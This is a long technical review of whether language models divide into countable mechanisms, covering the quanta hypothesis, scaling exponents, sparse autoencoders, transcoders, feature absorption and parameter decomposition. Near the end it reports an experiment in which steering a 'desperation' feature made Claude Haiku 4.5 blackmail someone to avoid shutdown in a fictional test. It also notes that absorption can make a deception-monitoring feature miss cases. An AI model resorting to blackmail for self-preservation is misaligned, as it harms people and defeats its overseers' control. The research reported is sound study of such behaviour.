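This is the best evidence so far that a gradual curve in a language model can hide sudden changes, though it does not yet show that every gradual curve does. The simple descriptions cover only selected groups, and Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the directions need not correspond to single skills. They also found that moving along an average direction raised the loss on more than half of the tokens, and they removed those tokens before grouping. In the quanta model, learning a new skill lowers the loss on the tokens that use it and does not affect the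 others. Either many of these directions mix several skills, or learning one skill often interferes with others.

### Skills that depend on each other

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can find quanta only after training, that the results often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory leaves out how skills build on one another.

Minniti and colleagues tried to add these dependencies. In their version, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the fraction of examples that require it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ directly might be very difficult for a network, but if it already has a module for squaring, it can apply that module three times, so κ is much smaller.

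The order in which a network learns skills depends on the mix of training data as well as on the skills themselves. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on pairs of tasks in which a "child" task could reuse the result of a "parent" task. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, the network learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently through shortcuts that didn't use the parent task. Two networks could therefore solve the same tasks with different sets of quanta, which makes it less likely that all models learn the same quanta in the same order.

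Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover quanta from a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They recorded which predictions each training update helped, then approximated that record with 13 candidate quanta, each either relevant or irrelevant to a given prediction. A simpler model built from these candidates, with about a third as many parameters, chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. This shows that a discrete description can capture much of the transformer's behaviour. But the method assumed from the start that each candidate was either relevant or not, and number names follow a short set of known rules. Minniti and colleagues say they have not tested the approach on natural language, where complex skills may develop gradually.

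### Are the sudden drops real?

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) object in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers create jumps by their choice of measurement, such as a test that requires ten correct digits in a row. This is a serious problem for claims about benchmarks, but it doesn't explain the sharp drops in Pythia's loss, because the loss on a token falls with any increase in the correct token's probability.

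Random variation is a better explanation for some of the drops. Training starts from random weights, and Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each size. There are now several runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds, and the loss on a single token varies between them. Among 10 million tokens, some will show a clean step by chance. As an extreme case, suppose a coin toss decided whether each of seven models had a high or low loss on a token. Of the 128 possible sequences, six go from high to low exactly once and stay there, so nearly 5% of tokens, or almost half a million, would appear to be monogenic. Real losses are far less random than that, but a researcher needs only a handful of examples for a figure.

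Michaud and colleagues suggested averaging many runs at each size to see whether the drops remain. If they did, noise could not explain them. A smooth average would be harder to interpret, because real drops that happen at different sizes in different runs would also produce one. This could happen, since the starting weights in the parity experiment seemed to affect which skills a network of a given size learned.

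Another objection is that a skill's mechanism can form gradually in the weights even when the loss drops suddenly. Barak and colleagues (2022) found that when networks learn a single sparse parity, the loss stays flat for a long time before it falls, but the weights make steady progress towards the solution throughout the flat period. The solvable model of Nam and colleagues behaves similarly.

A finished mechanism can be separate from the others even if training built it slowly. Slow formation therefore matters less for listing mechanisms than for following them over time, because a researcher who watches only the loss would notice a new mechanism late.

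### The evidence from exponents

The theory also predicts that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The best-known measurements come from the Chinchilla experiments, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) varied model size and the amount of training text. They reported exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the theory predicts about 0.25 for data. Michaud and colleagues said the results were closer to their prediction than to equal exponents, but judged the evidence across studies too messy to settle the matter.

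Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later refitted the Chinchilla results and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The theory predicts about 0.26 for data. Halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about 6.5 times as much text with an exponent of 0.37, and about 14 times as much with 0.26. The refitted data exponent is also larger than the parameter exponent, which the original theory does not allow for any value of α.

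The theory can fit this result if we relax its assumptions to let rarer quanta take up more parameters. Minniti and colleagues do this by having the number of parameters needed for the k-th quantum grow as k^δ. The parameter exponent is then α/(1+δ), while the data exponent remains α/(1+α). Setting α to 0.59 and δ to 0.68 reproduces both of the refitted numbers. With those values, the thousandth quantum would need about 100 times as many parameters as the first. The slope of the group sizes should then be about −1.59, far from the −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured, though their method is too imprecise to rule out −1.59. Nobody has measured δ independently, so the theory is harder to test when δ can be adjusted to fit the results.

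A test published in 2026 was kinder to the theory. The Chinchilla formula adds one term for limited parameters to another for limited data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

Here N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens in the training text and E is the irreducible loss. This implies that extra text reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. The quanta theory suggests otherwise, since a model with no room for more quanta can't make much use of more text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared it with a formula based on an essay by Michaud, in which parameters and data together limit the number of quanta:

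L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, which the models read repeatedly. Larger models benefited more from extra text. Xu and colleagues also tried a version of the formula called SoftQ, which adds a constant controlling how sharply the limit switches from parameters to data. The table gives the typical error of each formula, in the same units as the loss.

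| Formula | Constants to fit | All 20 models | Predicting the 400-million-token models from the rest | Another group's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta formula had about half the error of the Chinchilla formula with one constant fewer, and SoftQ's error was lower still. This supports the idea that parameters and data limit the same underlying quantity. It doesn't show that the quantity is a number of discrete skills, since Hutter's memorising learner would also need both room to store items and text in which to find them. Xu and colleagues also mention a separate theory, based on what networks can express, that leads to the same limiting behaviour. They trained their models on a small amount of text, repeated many times, so their results don't directly overturn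 the refitted Chinchilla exponents, which come from training on much more text with little repetition.

### A smooth alternative

Sharma and Kaplan (2022) explain scaling without any list of skills. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, they treat a network as approximating a smooth function, much as Hutter's grid does. Here d is the number of independent ways in which real data varies, which is far smaller than the number of values in each input. A network with N parameters can have roughly N regions, each with a width proportional to N^(-1/d), and fit a simple linear function in each. The error of a linear fit to a smooth curve is proportional to the square of the region's width. For losses that behave like squared error, the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the width, which gives

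L − L_∞ ∝ N^(-4/d)

An exponent of 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions. A larger network has smaller regions and a better fit everywhere, so the loss on each token should fall gradually, as it does for most tokens in Pythia. This account explains gradual curves without putting them in a special category. It explains sharp drops less well, if those turn out not to be noise, and it doesn't explain why tokens that share a recognisable rule have similar gradients.

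As with Hutter's learners, the power law alone is not enough to decide between the two. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives scaling from two measurable properties of text. It also cites experiments in which the loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on a network of points, had no obvious power-law structure.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill proposed a way to combine the two explanations using percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how clusters form when neighbouring points are linked at random. A few links produce many separate clusters, but with enough links one cluster spreads across the whole system. In Brill's model of a dataset, the separate clusters are discrete subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, like quanta. When one cluster dominates instead, a network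 has to approximate a smooth function over it, as in Sharma and Kaplan's account. Both cases lead to power laws in model size and data.

Brill tested the model on artificial datasets made from percolation simulations. The model shows that quanta and smooth approximation can come from a single description of data, but each applies to a different kind of dataset. To use the model on language, researchers would have to find out which kind ordinary text resembles.

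Interpretability researchers may not need the full quanta hypothesis. A weaker version could keep the claim that a network's computation divides into parts, with only a few in use on any one input, without requiring each part to appear suddenly. This version would be compatible with gradual loss curves and would not depend on the exponents. It would also lose much of the original theory's appeal, because a skill that improves gradually has no single scale at which a network learns it, so forecasters could no longer use the skill's frequency to predict when to expect it. Loss curves could not confirm or refute the weaker version, so researchers would have to test it by looking for the parts inside the network.

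## Can a model's internal activity be divided into a countable set of features?

Researchers most often look for a network's parts by trying to rewrite its activations as a sum of a few recognisable pieces. Sparse autoencoders do this automatically, and people can interpret many of the pieces. But researchers choose in advance how many pieces the full set, called a dictionary, will contain, and a larger dictionary divides the same activity differently. They therefore can't use a dictionary's size to count a model's features.

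### How a sparse autoencoder works

Barez and colleagues trace the idea to neuroscientists who proposed that the brain represents a scene with a few basic signals out of a large stock. When researchers broke photographs down in this way, the resulting patterns resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Early methods searched separately for the best combination of patterns for each data point, which would take far too long for a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to find the combination in one step.

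Let x be the n activations at one token in one layer. The autoencoder computes a strength for each of M dictionary entries, where M is much larger than n:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets negative or very small strengths to zero. The autoencoder then adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, which is a direction in the activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the training objective as minimising

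‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of entries with a non-zero strength. Raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer entries and reconstruct the activations less accurately. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million entries for Google's Gemma 3 language models, aiming for 10 to 150 active entries per token.

Researchers usually call the entries features, but the objective doesn't require an entry to match a property the model represents. To interpret an entry, they read the text on which it is most active and check which output tokens it directly makes more likely. McDougall and colleagues automated the first step. They showed a language model some text on which an entry was active and some on which it wasn't, and asked it to describe what activated the entry. The language model then had to use that description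 to pick out the active examples from a shuffled list. Rarely active entries tended to score better.

A good description of when an entry is active can still be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active entries that seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second turned out to be about numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked for the code for green.

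They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking entries and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which entry in each group would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions. It improved to 0.355 when it was also told which later entries each one influenced, so researchers need to know what an entry connects to in order to know what it does.

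### Imitating the computation

In Olah's comparison with a computer program, a sparse autoencoder finds variables in memory, but a mechanism is a piece of the code. Getting from the variables to the code is difficult in the MLP layers. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that a typical autoencoder entry combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. Tracing how one entry produces another can therefore involve most of the layer.

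A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with only a few active entries. Each entry reads from one direction and writes to another, so it works like a rule that adds one pattern when another is present. This is much closer to a mechanism than an autoencoder entry is. If researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one active entry on the input to a later one is linear, which makes it easy to calculate.

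Several layers of a model often build up the same feature together, so separate transcoders for each layer may list it several times. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each entry reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained one with 10 million entries on an 18-layer model and replaced all of the model's MLPs with it. The altered model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text.

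Even a transcoder that matched every output might compute them by different steps than the model does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues corrected the transcoder's errors on a prompt, so that it reproduced the model's activations exactly, and then disturbed both in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A transcoder's entries are therefore hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, which researchers have to test on the model.

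### Why the count depends on the dictionary

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small with 64 entries for every dimension of the residual stream, or 49,152 per layer and 589,824 in total. If the researchers had chosen 32 entries per dimension, the total would have been half as large.

Researchers can't use reconstruction accuracy or interpretability to decide when to stop adding entries to a dictionary. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better without becoming much harder to interpret, and they note that researchers don't agree on how to measure a dictionary's quality.

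Larger dictionaries add rare features and also replace some broad entries with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. A smaller dictionary might have one entry for mathematics where a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry. The objective rewards splitting because a single mathematics entry adds the same direction for both topics, which leaves the difference between them as error. An algebra entry can reproduce both what the topics share and what is specific to algebra, while still counting as one active entry.

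In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one entry for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L". They regard this kind of splitting as fairly harmless, since both entries are easy to identify and either level of detail could be useful, but it changes the feature count from one to two.

Splitting is a bigger problem when it hides what different inputs have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no entry that was active on all twelve. Entries also became less general as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary can therefore be more accurate while each entry explains less.

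Feature absorption is harder to spot. It happens when one feature always comes with another, as "this word is 'short'" always comes with "this word starts with S". Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data in which a broad feature was present in 25% of examples and a narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. With one entry for each feature, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 entries are active per example. The autoencoder can lower this average by adding the broad feature's direction to the narrow entry and switching the broad entry off whenever the narrow one is active. The average is then 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, with no loss of accuracy, and training found this solution. When the two features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both correctly.

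The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. One entry looked like a detector for words starting with S, but on "short" it was inactive and an entry for "short" was active instead. The "short" entry contained some of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, ablating the entry no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

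Because of absorption, an entry's label can be wrong in cases that nobody thought to check. Someone monitoring a model for deception might rely on an entry that seems to detect deception in general but is inactive in the cases that narrower entries cover. Absorption also makes dictionaries of different sizes hard to compare, because enlarging a dictionary can change what its existing entries mean.

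*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google DeepMind used a form of Matryoshka training, which is known to reduce absorption. This training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, so the autoencoder is more likely to keep broad entries. Researchers still have to choose the size of each part.

### Features that are circles and curves

Dictionary entries are single directions, but some features may need more than one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and do the same for the months. A point on a circle needs two coordinates. If Monday is at the far right and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, so that coordinate alone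 doesn't distinguish them. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for sums that wrap around, such as finding that two days after Saturday is Monday.

A researcher could count a model's representation of the days of the week as one circle, two directions or seven days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved an early-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a steady pace, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also tested whether the gaps between days represented times of day. Stating a time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

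Some of the evidence for a continuous circle comes from experiments in which moving between days changed the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened near the model's output, so the answer may depend on the layer.

Line length is a clearer case of a continuous quantity. Michaud and colleagues' clustering had identified line breaking in fixed-width text as a skill of a far smaller model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters are on the current line, although its tokens don't include character counts. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that these averages lay along a twisting curve, somewhat like a spiral. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Replacing only that six-dimensional part with the average for a different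 count changed where the model broke the line.

Ten of the 10 million entries in their dictionary covered the curve. Each was active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 for one and 45 to 65 for another, and the ranges widened as the count increased. Usually about two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so the ten entries are not just an accident of dictionary size. But there was some splitting, with three entries covering roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters but responding differently to lines of different widths.

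The ten entries and the curve describe the same thing, but the curve makes the next step of the computation much easier to follow. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width when the line is nearly full. Described with dictionary entries, this single rotation becomes many separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax".

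In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how autoencoders represent curved shapes in general. An autoencoder could use a small group of entries that are all active everywhere on the shape, or many entries that each cover one patch. They found an untidy mixture of the two, with some patches covered several times. They suggest this partly explains why retraining an autoencoder can give a different dictionary, since there are many ways to divide the same curve.

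They propose making such shapes the basic units of interpretability and found some by searching for entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The search is unreliable when an entry has several unrelated roles. Treating shapes as units would shorten the list, but each item would then need a description of its shape and what each position on it means.

### What the dictionary leaves out

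No current dictionary reproduces a model's activations exactly. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part, the reconstruction error, "dark matter", and on unusual inputs it can make up most of the activity relevant to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written with jumbled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. When they tried to trace the refusal back to the prompt, almost everything they found at the jumbled words was reconstruction error.

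Some of the error comes from dictionaries being too small, since larger ones pick up features that smaller ones miss entirely. But Engels and colleagues, cited by Chanin and colleagues, found that part of the error can't be broken down into linear pieces. If so, adding more directions might never remove that part.

A list of active entries also leaves out entries that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has entries that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. An explanation of why the model answered confidently has to include these suppressed entries, which must be picked out from millions of inactive ones.

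Attention is a larger gap. Transcoders replace only the MLPs, so they don't explain why the attention heads look at particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues showed this with a passage about Aunt Sally that ends with the word "Aunt". Their method showed that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the heads found it. A list of transcoder features would therefore omit this mechanism, which is called induction.

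McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders on the output of attention heads, but this describes what information the heads moved, not why they moved it. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each position. With about 100 active features per token, every pair of tokens has about 10,000 feature pairs. A July 2025 method in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains attention patterns through these interactions between features.

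### The case for using dictionaries anyway

Dictionaries can be useful without being complete or having a natural size. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking without one, by testing for quantities they expected the model to represent, but they made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the simpler curve only after the dictionary entries showed them what to look for. However, the entries' labels need checking, because T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automatic descriptions of autoencoder entries often miss their role in counting.

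Researchers can also use entries to change what a model does. Goel and colleagues tested several entries related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally refused. Strengthening one entry made it blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. This is good evidence that the entry can influence the behaviour, but not that it corresponds to a single mechanism.

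Recent work has moved towards practical uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it still released dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. At Anthropic, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) tried to reduce the number of entries an auditor has to read by training an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. In one example, an assistant answered a number puzzle incorrectly. The most active entries in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged dictionary had an entry for incorrect answers to such puzzles.

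An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged entries as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95%. They are also further from mechanisms, because the network never computes with the average of a whole turn. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's publications, lists a more radical alternative from May 2026, in which researchers trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. Free text has no fixed dictionary, so this approach does not try to count features.

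### Do researchers need a dictionary at all?

Dictionaries became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In an automated test by Ameisen and colleagues, neurons matched transcoder entries only when the researchers ignored the neurons' weaker activations. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce found that circuits built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder entries, which suggests that explanations in terms of neurons need not be unmanageably large. About 100 neurons were enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

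Neurons are the model's own parts, so researchers who use them instead of a dictionary don't have to train a second network or choose its size, and there is no reconstruction error. If 100 neurons can account for a behaviour, getting a short explanation isn't enough reason to train a dictionary.

A small circuit for one task is not yet a list of the network's mechanisms, though. A neuron may help with verb agreement in one sentence and do something unrelated in another, so knowing its role in one circuit may not help explain the next. Developers choose the number of neurons when they design the network, and training doesn't change it, so counting neurons doesn't measure how many mechanisms the network has learned.

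## Can the weights themselves be divided into mechanisms?

Neurons and dictionary entries describe a network through its activations. Since January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and later Goodfire have developed parameter decomposition methods, which divide up the weights instead. In a small language model, their latest method found about 10,000 parts, of which about 200 at each token were enough to roughly reproduce the model's prediction. The number of parts barely changed when the researchers allowed for more. But removing some combinations of parts that the method marks as unneeded wrecks the model's output, and the method did poorly in an outside test on larger models.

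### Writing the weights as a sum

All of a network's weights together form one long list of numbers, θ. A parameter decomposition looks for other lists of the same length that add up to it:

θ = θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_C

Removing a part means subtracting its numbers from the weights and running the network with what remains.

There are infinitely many ways to split a list of numbers into a sum, so researchers need some way to choose. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements:

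- **Faithfulness:** the parts add up to the network's own weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each part contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Each of these criteria rules out a useless answer. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single part. Without minimality, every weight could be its own part, even though most inputs would need nearly all of them. Without faithfulness, the parts could belong to a different network that happens to behave the same way.

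Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread over several layers, but together they form one part. Removing that part changes the output on text that requires the fact, but should make no difference on other text.

The requirements come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here, the description has to cover what the network does on each input, and it consists of the names and contents of the parts in use. Minimality reduces the number of parts to name, and simplicity makes each part shorter to write out. A neuron-by-neuron account would also be accurate, but longer than necessary because each neuron takes part in several unrelated computations.

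This approach also offers a way to solve Olah's problem of defining a feature so that a car detector counts and a "car and cat detector" does not. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, whether or not anyone can put that property into words. If a network processes cars and cats separately, treating the two processes as one mechanism makes the description too long, because it includes the machinery for cats in the account of every picture of a car. A combined mechanism would belong on the list only if the network had machinery for the combination.

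### The first method and its toy models

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method from Braun and colleagues, starts with a chosen number of random parts and trains them. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. Other terms in the training objective push the parts to add up to the original weights and to be simple.

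They tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses five inputs, most of which are usually zero, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has five columns, and each column matters only when the corresponding input is nonzero, so the right answer is five parts with one column each. Standard methods of factorising a matrix could find at most two parts, because the matrix has only two rows. APD found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but they were about 10% too small.

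Another toy network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to serve several functions. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also contained a piece of another function. APD gave similar but less tidy results when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

APD was impractical for anything larger. Every part is as big as the entire network, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would require storing 280 billion numbers. APD also worked only after extensive tuning. In particular, researchers had to choose k, the number of parts to keep, but the number of mechanisms a real model uses at once is one of the things they want to learn from the decomposition.

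### Smaller pieces and random masks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these huge parts with subcomponents. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, so it reads from one direction, V, and writes to one direction, U. Suppose V is (1, 0) and U is (2, 3). Given the activations (4, 7), the subcomponent reads 4 and writes 4 × (2, 3) = (8, 12). A matrix with 768 columns and 3,072 rows contains about 2.4 million numbers, but each subcomponent of it can be described with 768 + 3,072 = 3,840.

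A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A mechanism that involves several directions or layers appears as several subcomponents, and researchers have to group these afterwards.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaced the fixed k with a score called causal importance, g, which measures how much of a subcomponent's strength must be kept to preserve the output on a given input. At g = 1, the subcomponent must stay at full strength. At g = 0.3, weakening it to any level down to 30% should leave the output unchanged, and at g = 0, so should removing it. Small additional networks learn to predict these scores. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, called a mask, and penalises any change in the output. A separate penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a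 high score only if weakening it changes the output.

SPD recovered the five parts of the first toy network with the right directions and sizes within about 1% of the correct values. It also solved a version that APD had failed on, in which an extra matrix in the middle of the network leaves its two-dimensional input unchanged. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for this matrix and used two, the smallest number that can add up to it. A transcoder could keep dividing the same step into narrower entries, one for each kind of input.

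The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. APD split the network's output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD was right and that APD went wrong because k was badly chosen, but they say they were originally unsure which answer to expect. So even in a toy network, the known mechanisms were partly a matter of interpretation. SPD also split the matrix into about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on importance too high, although a later correction to how it handles masks largely fixed this.

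### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

The obvious way to test a decomposition is to remove all the unneeded parts at once and see whether the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition that passes this test perfectly but explains nothing. It contains an invented part for each training example, which produces the right output on that example and is declared the only important part there. One last part, which is never important, makes the parts sum to the original weights.

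Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so it outputs 3x, and it was trained on 100 examples. The invented part for each example can be another weight of 3. These 100 parts add up to 300, so a last part of −297 brings the total back to 3. Each example gets the correct output with only its own part switched on. All three requirements seem to hold, but the 100 parts are a lookup table of the training data. In a larger network, someone could build such a table from the inputs and outputs alone, without looking at how the network works.

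The solution is to require that the output stay the same no matter which unneeded parts researchers remove or how much they weaken them. The lookup table fails this test because the output becomes 6x if a second invented part stays on.

The stricter rule also identifies as important any parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the probability of a token and another lowers it by the same amount. Both would seem unneeded under the simple test, since removing them together leaves the output unchanged. The stricter rule also considers what happens when only one is removed, which does change the output.

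Most importantly for a list of mechanisms, the rule lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose ten parts explain one output and twelve explain another. If unneeded parts are harmless in any combination, a network containing all the parts from both explanations will still give both outputs. Researchers could keep adding explanations until they covered the whole network. Without this property, they might explain every output accurately and still have no consistent account of the model.

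### Training against the worst case

With 9,000 unneeded parts, there are 2^9000 ways to choose which ones to remove, even before considering partial removal, so nobody can test every combination. SPD tests random combinations, but a decomposition can do well on nearly all of these and still fail badly on a few. Bushnaq and colleagues found such failures when they trained with random masks alone, so they developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the masks that do the most damage.

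Each subcomponent's mask is

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1, so m lies between g and 1. The search can change r but not g, which means it can tamper freely only with subcomponents that the method has marked as unneeded. The masked matrix is the sum of all the subcomponents, each multiplied by its m, and the masks can differ from token to token.

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

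1. **Adversarial reconstruction** is the change in the model's output under masks chosen to make that change as large as possible.
2. **Stochastic reconstruction** is the change under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on and stops it from sacrificing typical cases to improve the worst ones.
3. **Importance minimality** penalises high values of g, so that few subcomponents count as important on each token.
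4. **Frequency minimality** encourages the method to split up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.
5. **The leftover penalty** keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original weights. Any remaining difference counts as an unneeded part, so the masks can remove it too.

The fourth term, the frequency term, is necessary because two unrelated mechanisms sometimes fit into a single rank-one piece. Importance minimality does not favour separating them, since one of the two halves would be needed whenever the combined piece was. The frequency term adds a penalty of roughly s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is important s times in a batch. Splitting a subcomponent used 1,000 times into two used 500 times each therefore lowers the total penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

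This penalty can also be justified in terms of description length. A small error in a subcomponent's numbers does harm every time the network uses that subcomponent, so a frequently used one needs a more precise description, which takes more information. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that the formula is the best one, and they have no general measure of how simple a computation is. They also point out that a short description of the weights in use is not necessarily a short description of what the network computes with them.

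### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Earlier work had applied SPD to parts of a language model, but Bushnaq and colleagues were the first in this line of work to decompose a full one. Their transformer has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the parts that convert tokens to and from internal numbers. They trained it on the Pile and allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices. VPD used 9,972, counting those with an average importance above one in a million. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

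Listing subcomponents shortens the explanation of one prediction, but not the description of the whole model. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 205 of them contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the 28 million weights. All 9,972 together contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, so the full list is not clearly shorter than the weights it describes.

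Researchers also need to know when each subcomponent matters. In VPD, a separate transformer predicts the importance of every subcomponent from the model's activations. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model itself has. The decomposition doesn't include a rule for when a subcomponent matters, but people can try to infer one from the tokens on which it is important.

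Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. In the second layer's attention matrices, one is important on the word "it", another on line breaks, and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". VPD treats attention matrices the same way as MLPs, so it covers the attention layers that transcoders leave out. Most of the attention subcomponents it found span several heads. A few are almost always in use, including two that help the model attend to recent tokens. Those two are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they barely fit the idea of a mechanism that matters on some inputs but not others.

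To measure how much of the model the decomposition captures, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposed model with different masks and without the leftover part. They compared its loss with the original model's at earlier points in training. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
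|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
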